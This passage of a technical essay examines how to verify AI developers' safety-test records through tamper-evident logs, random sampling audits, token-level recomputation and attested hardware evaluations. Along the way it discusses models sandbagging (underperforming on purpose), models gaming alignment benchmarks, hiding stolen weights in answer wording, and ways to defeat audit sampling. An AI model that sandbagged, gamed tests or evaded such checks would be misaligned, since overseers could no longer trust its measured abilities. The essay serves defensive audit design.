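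A second record helps against faulty software and dishonest employees. But a developer that runs both recorders can falsify both records, so either an outside party must run the second recorder, or hardware or cryptographic proofs must tie its record to the computation.

### Six misleading entries

Suppose a tester types 13% instead of 23% into entry 1,412. The entry is intact, signed, and in the right place in the log, but it is false. Anyone who counts the solved tasks in the transcript will find the mistake, and the developer can correct it with a new entry. The log does not show whether the tester slipped or lied. If slips were equally likely to raise or lower a score, the chance of ten in a row all lowering it would be about one in a thousand.

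A test of the wrong checkpoint can be hard to notice. If the tester loads checkpoint 38, a weaker model, but leaves the weight hash of checkpoint 41 on the form, the transcript is genuine but belongs to another model. An auditor who repeats the test on checkpoint 41 and gets 22% instead of the recorded 17% cannot conclude much, because the difference between two runs of the same model on a 100-task test has a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points (√2 × 4). The testing software should therefore hash the weights it loads, though outsiders would still have to trust that software.

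The grading program can also be wrong. Suppose the target computer printed the hidden flag in an error message on six tasks, and the grader counted these as successes. The correct score for entry 1,412 is then 17%, and the developer was right to set the 23% aside.

Grading errors can also make a model look weaker than it is. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, published a result for the model Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the researcher Nicholas Carlini reported within about a week that the model did far better with a different scaffold, especially after a few grading errors were corrected. The leaderboard's staff checked this and declared the benchmark solved. In a test of hacking ability, such errors could hide a dangerous capability.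 If the developer has logged hashes of the transcripts, an auditor can check that the transcripts are the originals and grade them again.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The record that it solved only 17 tasks is then true, but it is wrong to conclude that it could not have solved more. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) considers how testers could justify assuming that they have brought out a model's full abilities. For threats from human attackers, it may be enough to give testers more access than the public has, including versions of the model without safety training. For harm the model might cause on its own, the paper finds it unclear how anyone could justify the assumption.

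An entry can have all five properties and still mislead if the test is badly designed. Suppose every task requires the model to write an attack from scratch, whereas a real attacker could combine published ones. As Barnett and Thiergart explain, a low score is reassuring only if a model that fails the test tasks must also fail at the dangerous activity. They want developers to publish such assumptions and justify them to outside experts. A developer could also log its assumptions before the test, so it could not rewrite them once it knew the score.

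Finally, the head of safety might sign the approval after 30 seconds without reading it. The signature would be authentic, but it wouldn't show that anyone considered the runs that the approval sets aside. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on machines. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations is not evidence of either the understanding or the awareness. Logging when the approver opened each document would expose the 30-second approval, but an approver could leave a document open for an hour without reading it.

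### The argument that tamper-evidence is worth little

These cases suggest an argument against the whole approach:

1. Logs and signatures protect a record only once it is in the log.
2. Until then, the developer decides what to test, how to grade it and whether to record it.
3. A developer that wants to deceive will therefore do so before the record enters the log.
4. An honest developer would not have altered its records anyway.
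5. So the log catches almost nobody, and it makes false records look reliable.

The first premise is correct. The second is true of most internal tests, though not of tests that outsiders run and record themselves. The fourth treats a company as a single person. But an honest tester may record 23%, and a log protects that record if a manager wants to change it months later, after an accident.

The warning about false confidence in the conclusion is fair. Dai and colleagues asked AI models to read agents' records and identify which evidence had support beyond the agent's own words. The models overestimated the share of evidence with such support by 18 to 55 percentage points. An official who sees "cryptographically verified" on a safety report could make the same mistake, so the report should specify which of the five properties someone has checked.

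The third premise carries most of the argument, and it assumes that deceiving early is as easy as deceiving late.

### Why it is harder to lie early

A company that keeps a tamper-evident log has to falsify a record before logging it, and so before it knows which records will matter. Haber and Stornetta made the same point about timestamps. For example, a 17% score looks harmless under a 20% threshold but becomes a problem if a regulator later sets the limit at 15%.

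Inventing a run also requires 100 detailed transcripts and a tester willing to sign them. Language models have made such transcripts easier to fake. The signature matters more, because it identifies a person whom investigators can question and who may not want to take the blame for the company.

To go undetected, a false record must agree with later evidence, such as the next checkpoint's scores, outside tests, computer usage records and reports of real attacks. If each of 50 later records had an independent 2% chance of exposing the lie, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. But real records are not independent, and somebody has to compare them. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model and benchmark combinations they examined had published results from only one party, so there is often nothing to compare. When several organisations had reported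 on the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of the cases, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of lying.

If a company signs a false log entry, it has made a false statement on a known date, which is harder to explain to investigators as a lost file or a misremembered score. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". Their standard does not cover legal liability or damage to reputation, so the strength of the deterrent depends on the regulator or court that imposes the penalty.

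A log does more to deter a developer from inventing a 17% run than from hiding a 23% run, because leaving out a run requires no transcripts and no signature. The experiment by Dai and colleagues found a similar difference. When asked whether records were faithful, an AI model flagged all 14 with an invented sentence but only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply. The second result is hardly better than guessing, since the model also flagged 5 of 13 honest records.

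### Are companies' claims precise enough to verify?

Even a complete and true log is of little use if the developer's claims are too vague to compare with it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR raises this objection about the risk that humans lose control of AI. Cotra argues that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark. Cotra also argues that companies' claims about this risk are too general to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra therefore thinks the most urgent need is to produce much more concrete evidence, and that outside investigators should work like scientists and publish as much of their evidence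 as they can, so that readers can reach their own conclusions.

Evidence for this view extends beyond loss of control. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* cites OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI did not explain how it reached this conclusion or what results would change it. After a pilot assessment of AI companies in early 2026, METR called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public.

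If Cotra is right, a developer could log the sentence "the remaining risk is acceptable" in a record that nobody tampers with, and an auditor would still have nothing to check. Logging might also do harm if companies recorded whatever was easy to measure and presented the result as verified safety. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and checking hashes takes time they could use to design better tests.

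One answer is to make claims more precise. According to Zhao, people can check a claim if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "We tested the model carefully for hacking ability" meets none of these conditions. A developer could instead write, "In September, no run of hacking test 3.2 on checkpoint 41 scored above the 20% threshold in version 5 of our framework. The testing service's log and the cloud provider's usage records will settle this, and one higher score disproves it."

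The new claim is much narrower than the old one, and Zhao acknowledges the same about an example of his own. The new claim leaves open whether test 3.2 measures what an attacker could really do, which is Cotra's point. Her objection therefore shows that logs cannot verify "our model is safe", but it is not a reason to avoid using them to check whether a company followed its own procedures.

Logs can also support the kind of research that Cotra wants. If a developer keeps its test transcripts from 2026 and logs their hashes, researchers with better methods can study the original transcripts in 2028. Nobody can create a trustworthy record of those tests afterwards. Cotra admits that outsiders generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, and that METR did not publish the prompts behind its investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. An evaluator in that position could publish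 a cryptographic commitment to its prompts and later show them to a second reviewer, who could check them against the commitment.

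## Random sampling audits of committed records

The developer in the example ran 2,000 tests in a quarter. If each test had 100 tasks, the log covers 200,000 transcripts, far more than an auditor could regrade. The auditor can check a random sample instead, much as financial auditors check a sample of invoices. The auditor can calculate beforehand how often this will catch false records, but only if the developer commits to every record before it learns which ones the auditor will open.

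### The order of the steps

1. The developer publishes a tree head covering all 2,000 records, and witnesses countersign it.
2. A random value appears that nobody could have predicted when the witnesses signed.
3. A public program turns this value into 100 entry numbers.
4. The developer opens those 100 entries by handing over each record, the random number in its commitment and an inclusion proof.
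5. The auditor checks each record against the head, then examines whether it is true.

The random value can come from a public source, such as the random numbers that NIST publishes. The auditor and the developer agree in advance on which number to use, for example the one for noon on the Monday after the quarter ends. The program hashes that number together with 1, divides the result by 2,000, and takes the remainder plus one as the first entry number. It does the same with 2, 3 and so on, skipping repeats, until it has 100 entries. Anyone can rerun the program to confirm that the auditor did not choose entries to suit its client.

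### When the developer can predict or repeat the draw

If the developer learns the 100 entry numbers to be audited before it commits, it can write those records carefully and falsify any of the others without the audit detecting it.

Cryptographers often use a hash of the commitment instead of waiting for an outside random value. That is dangerous here because the developer can compute the hash in private. If 20 of the 2,000 records are false, about 36% of all possible samples of 100 contain none of them. The developer can keep changing the random number in one record, which changes the commitment and therefore the sample, until the sample contains no false records. This takes about three tries on average. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, tried this attack on their own system for proving that a server ran the right model. With the small model GPT-2, each try took 12.5 milliseconds.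 A larger sample would not help much. If only 5% of samples missed every false record, the developer would need 20 tries on average, or a quarter of a second at that speed.

An outside random value prevents this only if the developer has a single head. A developer that registered 50 heads could wait for the draw and then present whichever one gave a harmless sample. Lim and Yong therefore require a service that accepts exactly one commitment per request before the random value exists. They also bar the audited party from choosing which past value of a public source of randomness applies. For the quarterly log, the witnesses enforce the single commitment, because an honest witness never signs two conflicting heads.

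### How many records to open

Let N be the number of records, D the number of false ones and n the number that the auditor opens. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n records out of N, and C(N − D, n) of them avoid every false record. The chance of opening at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

For example, if two of five records are false and the auditor opens two at random, there are ten possible pairs. Three contain only true records, so the auditor has a 70% chance of opening at least one false record. The table applies the formula to the log of 2,000 records.

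| False records | Chance that a sample of 100 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,900 |
| 5 | 23% | about 900 |
| 20 | 64% | about 280 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 58 |

The chance that a random sample includes a false record depends much more on the share of records that are false than on the length of the log. If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 100 includes at least one false record about 63% of the time, even in a log of two million records.

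Repeated audits also raise the chance of detecting falsification. A developer that falsified 20 records every quarter would have less than a 2% chance of getting through four audits of 100 records each, compared with 81% if it falsified one record every quarter.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every false record they open. At the 37% rate that human readers achieved in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, a sample of 100 would expose a developer with 20 false records about 31% of the time instead of 64%. Better checks can therefore improve detection more than a bigger sample.

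### Opening the important records every time

A developer that wants to release a model may need to falsify only one score, and a uniform sample of 100 from 2,000 records has a 5% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore always open the records that a release depends on. If 40 of the 2,000 records concern the hacking test on checkpoint 41, the auditor can open all 40, which guarantees opening any false score among them, and draw the other 60 at random from the remaining 1,960.

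To find those 40 records, the auditor needs the test name and weight hash of every entry. If the developer committed to each field separately, it can reveal these two fields for the whole log and keep the rest closed. It could still move the 23% run out of the important group by recording the wrong test name or weight hash. That run would then have only a 3% chance of being randomly sampled, but the false label would be hard to explain if the auditor found it.

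### When the developer refuses to open a record

If the auditor excuses one missing transcript per audit, the developer can claim to have lost a false one that was chosen for checking. With 20 false transcripts and a sample of 100, the chance of exposure falls from 64% to 26%, because the sample now has to include at least two of them. The auditor should treat a claimed loss as a refusal, count it as a failed check, and never draw a substitute. Lim and Yong also keep refusals separate from passes, and leave the penalty to whoever runs the audit.

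A developer's refusal to show the auditor a sampled record does not prove that the record was false. The transcript might describe how to make a biological weapon, in which case the contract could name a second reader with the right clearance. If the law requires the developer to erase personal data, the developer should log each erasure when it happens, so that it cannot invent one after the auditor draws the sample. The auditor should ask about the erasures if there are many.

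### Recomputing a transcript

The auditor first matches the opened record's hashes, counts the solved tasks and regrades the answers, as described earlier. These checks don't show that checkpoint 41 produced the transcript. Rerunning the hacking test gives only weak evidence of this, because two honest runs can easily differ by five or six percentage points. Recomputation is more precise because it checks the recorded text token by token.

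A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary at each position. In a common method, the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise depends on a starting number called the seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce it. An auditor with the weights, the settings and the seed can feed in the whole recorded transcript at once, get the model's scores for every position, and see which token should have come next each time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this single pass is 3 to 10 times as fast as writing the text. Because the auditor always continues from the recorded token, one small difference doesn't affect the comparison at later positions.

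Small differences occur even when everyone is honest, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from the left gives 100, because 100.4 rounds down at each step. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds up to 101. On a graphics processor (GPU), the order of addition depends on how many requests the server handles in one batch. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of the two leading tokens and changed the rest of the text.

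Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data on a GPU always gives exactly the same result. In the experiments for *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), batch size could change an output, but the text of the other requests in the batch never did. If a developer records the batch size, it is therefore much easier for a rerun to match the recorded output exactly.

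### DiFR: allowing for small differences

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measure how far the recorded text departs from what the model should have written. For each position, their method Token-DiFR computes

δ = (s[v] + T·g[v]) − (s[r] + T·g[r])

Here r is the recorded token, v is the token the checker computes, s is the model's score, g is the noise from the seed, and T is the temperature. δ is how far r falls behind v, so it is zero when the two tokens are the same. Rounding might produce a δ of 0.1, while a token from another model might produce a δ of 3. The checker averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

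Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each set-up. With the same seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method needed about 300 tokens to detect weights secretly stored in a 4-bit format, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. An earlier checkpoint would probably differ from checkpoint 41 at least as much as a 4-bit copy does, but the study did not test this. The method was weaker when the pool of honest runs came from different types of GPU, and on the largest model it then failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

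Token-DiFR requires almost no extra work from the developer, who only has to keep the seeds and settings. In a variant, the developer also records compressed copies of the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. This variant detected the 4-bit copy from two tokens. But matching activations show only that the model could have read the text, not that it wrote it. A developer could invent a failed hacking attempt, run the model over it and record matching activations. Safety tests therefore need the check that uses seeds.

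Developers have their own reason to build such audits, which is to protect their models from theft. Rinberg and colleagues designed a similar check to catch a hacked server that smuggles out a model's weights by hiding them in the wording of its answers. An isolated computer recomputes a random subset of the logged answers. On a model with 30 billion weights, this limited what an attacker could hide to under 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that sends a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The design assumes a tamper-evident log and a random selection that the attacker cannot predict. An outside auditor needs the same two things. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Rinberg presented a working prototype in May.

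### How much slack the tolerance leaves

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often recomputed answers differ from the originals when the developer is honest. Across four models, only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed, but 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one difference. An auditor who required an exact match would therefore routinely accuse honest developers.

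Their method collects evidence over many answers. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the checker multiplies it by

E = 1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ, which is chosen using only earlier answers, sets how strongly the checker reacts. The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 200. Honest answers do not make the evidence grow on average, so the chance that they ever trigger the alarm is at most 0.5%, plus a further 0.5% to cover errors in estimating q.

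This caught every simulated attacker who did not know the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seeds and changed tokens only where two were nearly tied often went undetected for all 250 answers. The second result matters more for an audit, because a dishonest developer knows its own seeds. Where two tokens are nearly tied, it could choose the one that led the model towards failure, and a long transcript offers many such choices. Finding the useful ones would take many private runs, but the possibility is a good reason to remove the differences entirely.

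### Making the outputs identical

Software can force GPUs to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this and got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of the same prompt. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this first version reduced server throughput by about 61.5%, and the team behind the SGLang serving program later cut the loss to about 34%. In tests for *CoRun* (2026), the loss was as high as 74%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it does the same throughout training and inference with minimal overhead.

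Qi and colleagues made outputs reproducible with less overhead by fixing the shape of the batch. The server gives the protected request the same position and amount of space every time, whatever else it is processing. Outputs were identical in all their tests, while ordinary batching gave the same text only 52.6% of the time. Fixing the batch shape added 0.5% to 0.8% to the response time. The guarantee applies only if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same, so the auditor needs a matching machine.

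Even the slowest of these methods would be affordable for safety tests. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that only some work, such as evaluation and auditing, needs identical outputs. With a 74% loss, the developer would need almost four times as many computers for its 2,000 test runs, but it could serve its customers as before.

The record must also contain enough to repeat the run. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the exact versions of the model and tokenizer, the hardware and software, the decoding settings, the requests and the hashes of the raw outputs. An auditor recomputing a 2026 test in 2028 will also need the same type of GPU, or must allow for small differences in the outputs.

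### Genuine transcripts that still mislead

A developer could run the hacking test with ten different seeds and log only the run with the lowest score. An auditor who recomputed that run would confirm it, because the model really did produce it. To prevent this, the developer could log the start of each run and then derive the seed from a public random value released afterwards. A private run would have a different seed, so the developer could not pass it off as the logged one. Each new attempt would need its own logged start, and the auditor could count them.

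Recomputing the model's tokens also doesn't check whether the replies it received were authentic. In a hacking test, the model types commands and the target computer replies. If the developer replaced a useful reply with an error message, the model might fail as a result, and its recomputed tokens would still match the record. To catch this, the auditor would have to run the recorded commands on a fresh copy of the target.

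The auditor needs access to the weights, which the developer will not want to hand over. The auditor could work on the developer's premises, or the developer could reveal only tiny parts of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the weights and to every activation in a Merkle tree. The auditor picks a random output and follows one random path back to the input, verifying the arithmetic at each step. This takes the developer milliseconds, whereas a full cryptographic proof takes minutes. The method mainly detects a swapped model, and each check reveals a few weights. Spot checks inside zero-knowledge proofs can avoid revealing any.

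### AFTUNE: sampling a training process

A test record is of little use if someone secretly retrains the model afterward. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies commit-then-sample to fine-tuning, which is extra training of an existing model, and to the answers the fine-tuned model gives later. Its system, AFTUNE, is for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they are not allowed to see.

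AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. The company saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the customer their hashes. The customer later picks some blocks to be checked in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot look into. The TEE loads the saved inputs, checks the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results. The customer learns whether they match but never sees the weights.

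On models with 8 and 14 billion weights, AFTUNE made training 11% to 36% slower. It stored 131 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, so a million examples on the larger model would need roughly 90 to 150 terabytes. Checking one block in the TEE took 21 to 122 seconds, and several TEEs can check blocks in parallel.

Jin and colleagues calculated the chance of catching a company that had tampered with 10% of the training data. Checking a random 20% of all blocks would catch it 35.9% of the time. Checking 10% of all blocks, chosen from those that take in the data, would catch it 97.8% of the time. This targeted check requires the customer to guess the type of attack correctly and keep its plan secret. Jin and colleagues recommend checking blocks only after training is over, because a company that sees which blocks the customer checks during training can tamper with others.

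The comparison has to allow for rounding here too. Jin and colleagues found that bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, produced rounding errors in answer checks as large as some deliberate changes that altered the model's output. They recommend using at least the more precise float32 for these checks. Bfloat16 was good enough for checking training because harmful changes to the weights were far larger than the rounding errors.

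### Runs that are not in the log

The detection formula applies only to false records in the log. If the developer never logged the 23% run, it cannot be in the sample, even if the auditor opens and recomputes every record.

The auditor can look for missing runs by sampling from the records of jobs run on the developer's computers instead of from the log. Suppose these records list 10,000 jobs in the quarter, including 100 tests that nobody logged. If the auditor picks 300 jobs at random, finds out what each one was and asks for the log entry of every test, the chance of finding at least one unlogged test is about 95%. If the 23% run is the only one missing, the chance is 3%. The method works only if the developer cannot edit the records of jobs.

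## Running safety evaluations inside attested hardware

An auditor who recomputes a transcript needs access to the weights and must wait until the test ends. Some processors can produce evidence about a test while it runs. The test takes place in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the kind of protected area in which AFTUNE repeats blocks of training. The chip encrypts the TEE's memory and, in a process called remote attestation, signs a statement identifying the software running there.

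### Why both sides have something to hide

Developers want to keep their model weights private, and auditors want to keep their test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that existing arrangements protect evaluators poorly, because an evaluator that queries a model over the internet sends its questions to the developer's own machines. They give this as the reason OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not on the fully private questions.

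A developer has an incentive to swap models, submitting a version that does well in audits and giving customers a more useful one.

A TEE can keep both the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions secret during a safety test. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Double Blind Evals* with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short program that compares two numbers, prints the answer and deletes everything. Each checks that the TEE is running that program before sending in a balance. In a safety test, the weights and the questions take the place of the balances.

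### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose the developer in the example wants an auditor to test checkpoint 41.

1. When it makes the chip, the manufacturer builds in a secret from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can recognise a signature from a genuine chip.
2. The machine starts up. Each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware to the operating system to the testing program. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
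3. The TEE creates a new pair of keys for this session. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the new public key and a random number that the auditor has just sent.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the measurements with the expected values, and looks for its random number, which rules out an old report. The developer makes the same checks with a random number of its own.
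5. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the weights so that only this TEE can read them, and sends them in. The auditor does the same with the test.
6. The TEE decrypts both, runs the test and produces a signed result containing the score and the hashes of the code, the weights and the test.
7. The TEE shuts down, and the chip destroys the temporary key that encrypted its memory.

The auditor needs a source for the expected values in step 4, because a measurement alone doesn't identify the software. Trask and colleagues want the software to be public and its builds reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the source code gets an identical file with the same hash. The auditor can then compute the expected values or ask somebody it trusts to do so. One honest person who gets a different value can expose a substitution.

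Reproducible builds cannot cover the lowest layers, because chip makers keep that code closed. Trask and colleagues argue that the risk is limited, since this code is the same for every customer and the machine's operator cannot alter it to deceive one auditor.

Matching measurements are also useless if the approved software is insecure. If it allows remote logins, an administrator can log in after the check and change the program. Software in a TEE must therefore exclude remote logins and tightly limit what it can send out.

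### What the signed result says

The result records which code, weights and test produced the score, and the TEE can publish it in an append-only log. This rules out two of the misleading entries described earlier. A tester can no longer type 13% instead of 23%, and can no longer load checkpoint 38 while entering 41 on the form, because the software hashes the weights it loads.

It doesn't show that the test was any good. If the approved grading program has a bug, the chip will sign the wrong score.

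The chip also cannot verify events outside the TEE. If the target computer in a hacking test is an ordinary machine, the developer can falsify its replies, and the chip will still sign the resulting score. The targets therefore have to run inside the TEE or on other attested machines.

### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version with three protocols on Nitro Enclaves, the TEEs that Amazon rents out through AWS.

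Before the test, the developer sends its encrypted model to a trusted execution environment (TEE), which quantizes it and returns the smaller copy, still encrypted. The TEE publishes an attestation linking the hashes of the original and the copy. The developer does this because the full model may be too large for the TEE that runs the test.

For an audit, the developer loads the encrypted model into a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the auditor loads the encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs them in a sandbox that stops either party's code from interfering with the measurements. It outputs one overall score and an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test.

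At inference, a customer uses the model through a trusted execution environment (TEE) that first downloads the earlier attestations. If the hash of the loaded weights does not match them, the TEE stops. Otherwise, the customer gets each answer with an attestation linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. The customer could later show this to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

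Schnabl and colleagues tested the prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, stored at 4 bits per weight to save memory. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), summaries of news articles (XSum), and messages that may provoke toxic answers (ToxicChat). For comparison, they also ran the 4-bit version on ordinary processors without a TEE and the usual 16-bit version on a GPU.

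| | Processor with TEE | Processor without TEE, same number of cores | Processor without TEE, same hourly price | GPU without TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
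| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that running an evaluation in a TEE costs 2.2 times as much as running it on an ordinary processor. Based on their prices, it costs about 48 times as much as using a GPU. The paper gives this ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares a processor without a TEE to a GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from using processors that are slow at this kind of work, not from the TEE.

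The speed rules out long tests. In the example, each attempt at a hacking task in entry 1,412 could use up to 2 million tokens. At 1.84 tokens a second, an attempt that used them all would take about 12.5 days, and the test has 100 tasks with five attempts each.

The TEE does not seem to have caused the loss of accuracy, since the processors without one scored about the same. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the loss to the 4-bit format and to a limit on how much text the model could take in at once. With 500 questions, each score has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so the 7.5-point gap with the GPU is probably real.

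A loss of accuracy makes a dangerous model look safer in a safety test. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy the full model based on an audit of the smaller copy. The preparation protocol proves that the copy came from the original, but the original could still score 23% on a test where the copy scores 17%. The auditor would have to hold the copy to a stricter threshold or insist on testing the full model.

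### Tests on protected GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version using GPUs might still cost about five times as much as ordinary GPU inference. NVIDIA's H100 and its newer chips can join a TEE on the main processor over encrypted links, and later measurements of the overhead are far lower. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives a slowdown of under 7% for an 8-billion-weight Llama model and almost none for one with 70 billion.

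*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but their method is careful. They ran the same models on the same machine with eight B200 GPUs, changing only whether confidential computing was on. Well-configured inference lost about 1% to 3% of its speed, so a ten-hour test would take about 6 to 18 minutes longer. Training lost 10% to 13%.

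With unmodified software, the performance loss was often 30% to 40%. Encryption hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic, but it adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction the main processor sends to the GPU. Common serving software sends around 185 instructions for each step of text generation, which adds over 2 milliseconds. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay. Another large loss came from software that stopped the GPU after each step to copy out the new tokens. A patch fixed this.

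The performance loss also depends on the test. On a model spread over eight GPUs, it was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048. With 32,000 tokens of input, it was too small to measure. Hacking tests produce long transcripts, so they should be among the tests with smaller losses.

### The Gemini pilot

Trask and colleagues describe a 2026 pilot that was the first test of a company's secret model on somebody else's secret questions. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, had tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, but using GPT-2, a small public model, and five questions from a biology dataset. In the 2026 pilot, Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. The questions came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed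 them before. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

The model ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Staff at AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and graded them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. Trask and colleagues do not publish the scores, so the pilot shows that the procedure works but provides no evidence about the model's safety.

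Google's software for running Gemini and the auditor's grading software may both contain trade secrets, so the design has to handle secret code as well as secret data. Each side can redact parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. These functions come from public libraries and cannot send data out of the TEE. Nothing runs until both sides have approved it. One side rents the machine, which gives it no special power except to switch the machine off.

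The pilot fell short of this design in three ways. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only public functions was too much work, so AVERI agreed to run code that nobody outside Google could fully inspect. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system builds because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report.

Trask and colleagues say that a TEE gives strong guarantees if the cloud provider and the chip maker are unlikely to collude. But here Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, and AVERI still had to trust it on several points that the design is supposed to let AVERI check. A developer that wanted to convince sceptics could rent the machine from a rival cloud company and let the auditor use its own software to verify the report.

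According to Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review, not hardware speed.

### Models of several terabytes

In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues wrote that protected GPUs could not yet work together. By June 2026 Asad and Grunseid were running models across eight protected B200 GPUs connected by encrypted links. Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight hold about 1.5 terabytes. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each would fit, with room left for the data it needs while running.

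A three-terabyte model would need at least two or three such machines. With the protection on, GPUs in different machines have to exchange data through both machines' main processors instead of directly. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much slower this is. *AViD Workshop 2026* reported in May that current systems were typically unsuitable for frontier models with several terabytes of weights.

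NVIDIA's next platform is meant to remove this limit. NVIDIA describes its Vera Rubin NVL72 as a rack of 72 GPUs with protection across the whole rack, and StorageReview calls it the first system to offer this. Even if each GPU had only as much memory as a B200, the rack would hold about 13 terabytes. Until developers have such racks and somebody has measured their performance, a developer with a very large model can test a quantized copy, with the drawback described above, or run a slower test across several machines.

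### Looking inside the model

These tests all rely only on what the model writes, so they would miss a model that underperforms on purpose and might miss one whose dangerous knowledge the developer had hidden rather than removed. Researchers can look for both problems by studying the model's activations, but developers guard these closely because an outsider might use them to reconstruct the model.

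*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes letting evaluators run such studies inside a TEE. Their tools would reach the model through a standard interface that exposes certain signals but never the weights, and a controlled exit would limit what leaves the TEE. If an evaluator could take out one megabyte per test, copying a one-terabyte model would take a million tests. A much smaller leak could still reveal a trade secret, such as the arrangement of the model's layers, so someone would also have to check the contents of the data taken out.

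The proposal describes three ways of dividing trust between the parties, so that more developers might agree to take part. The protected hardware is ready for use, according to the proposal, but the interface exists only as a design and would first be tested at a small pilot facility.

### Attacks on the hardware

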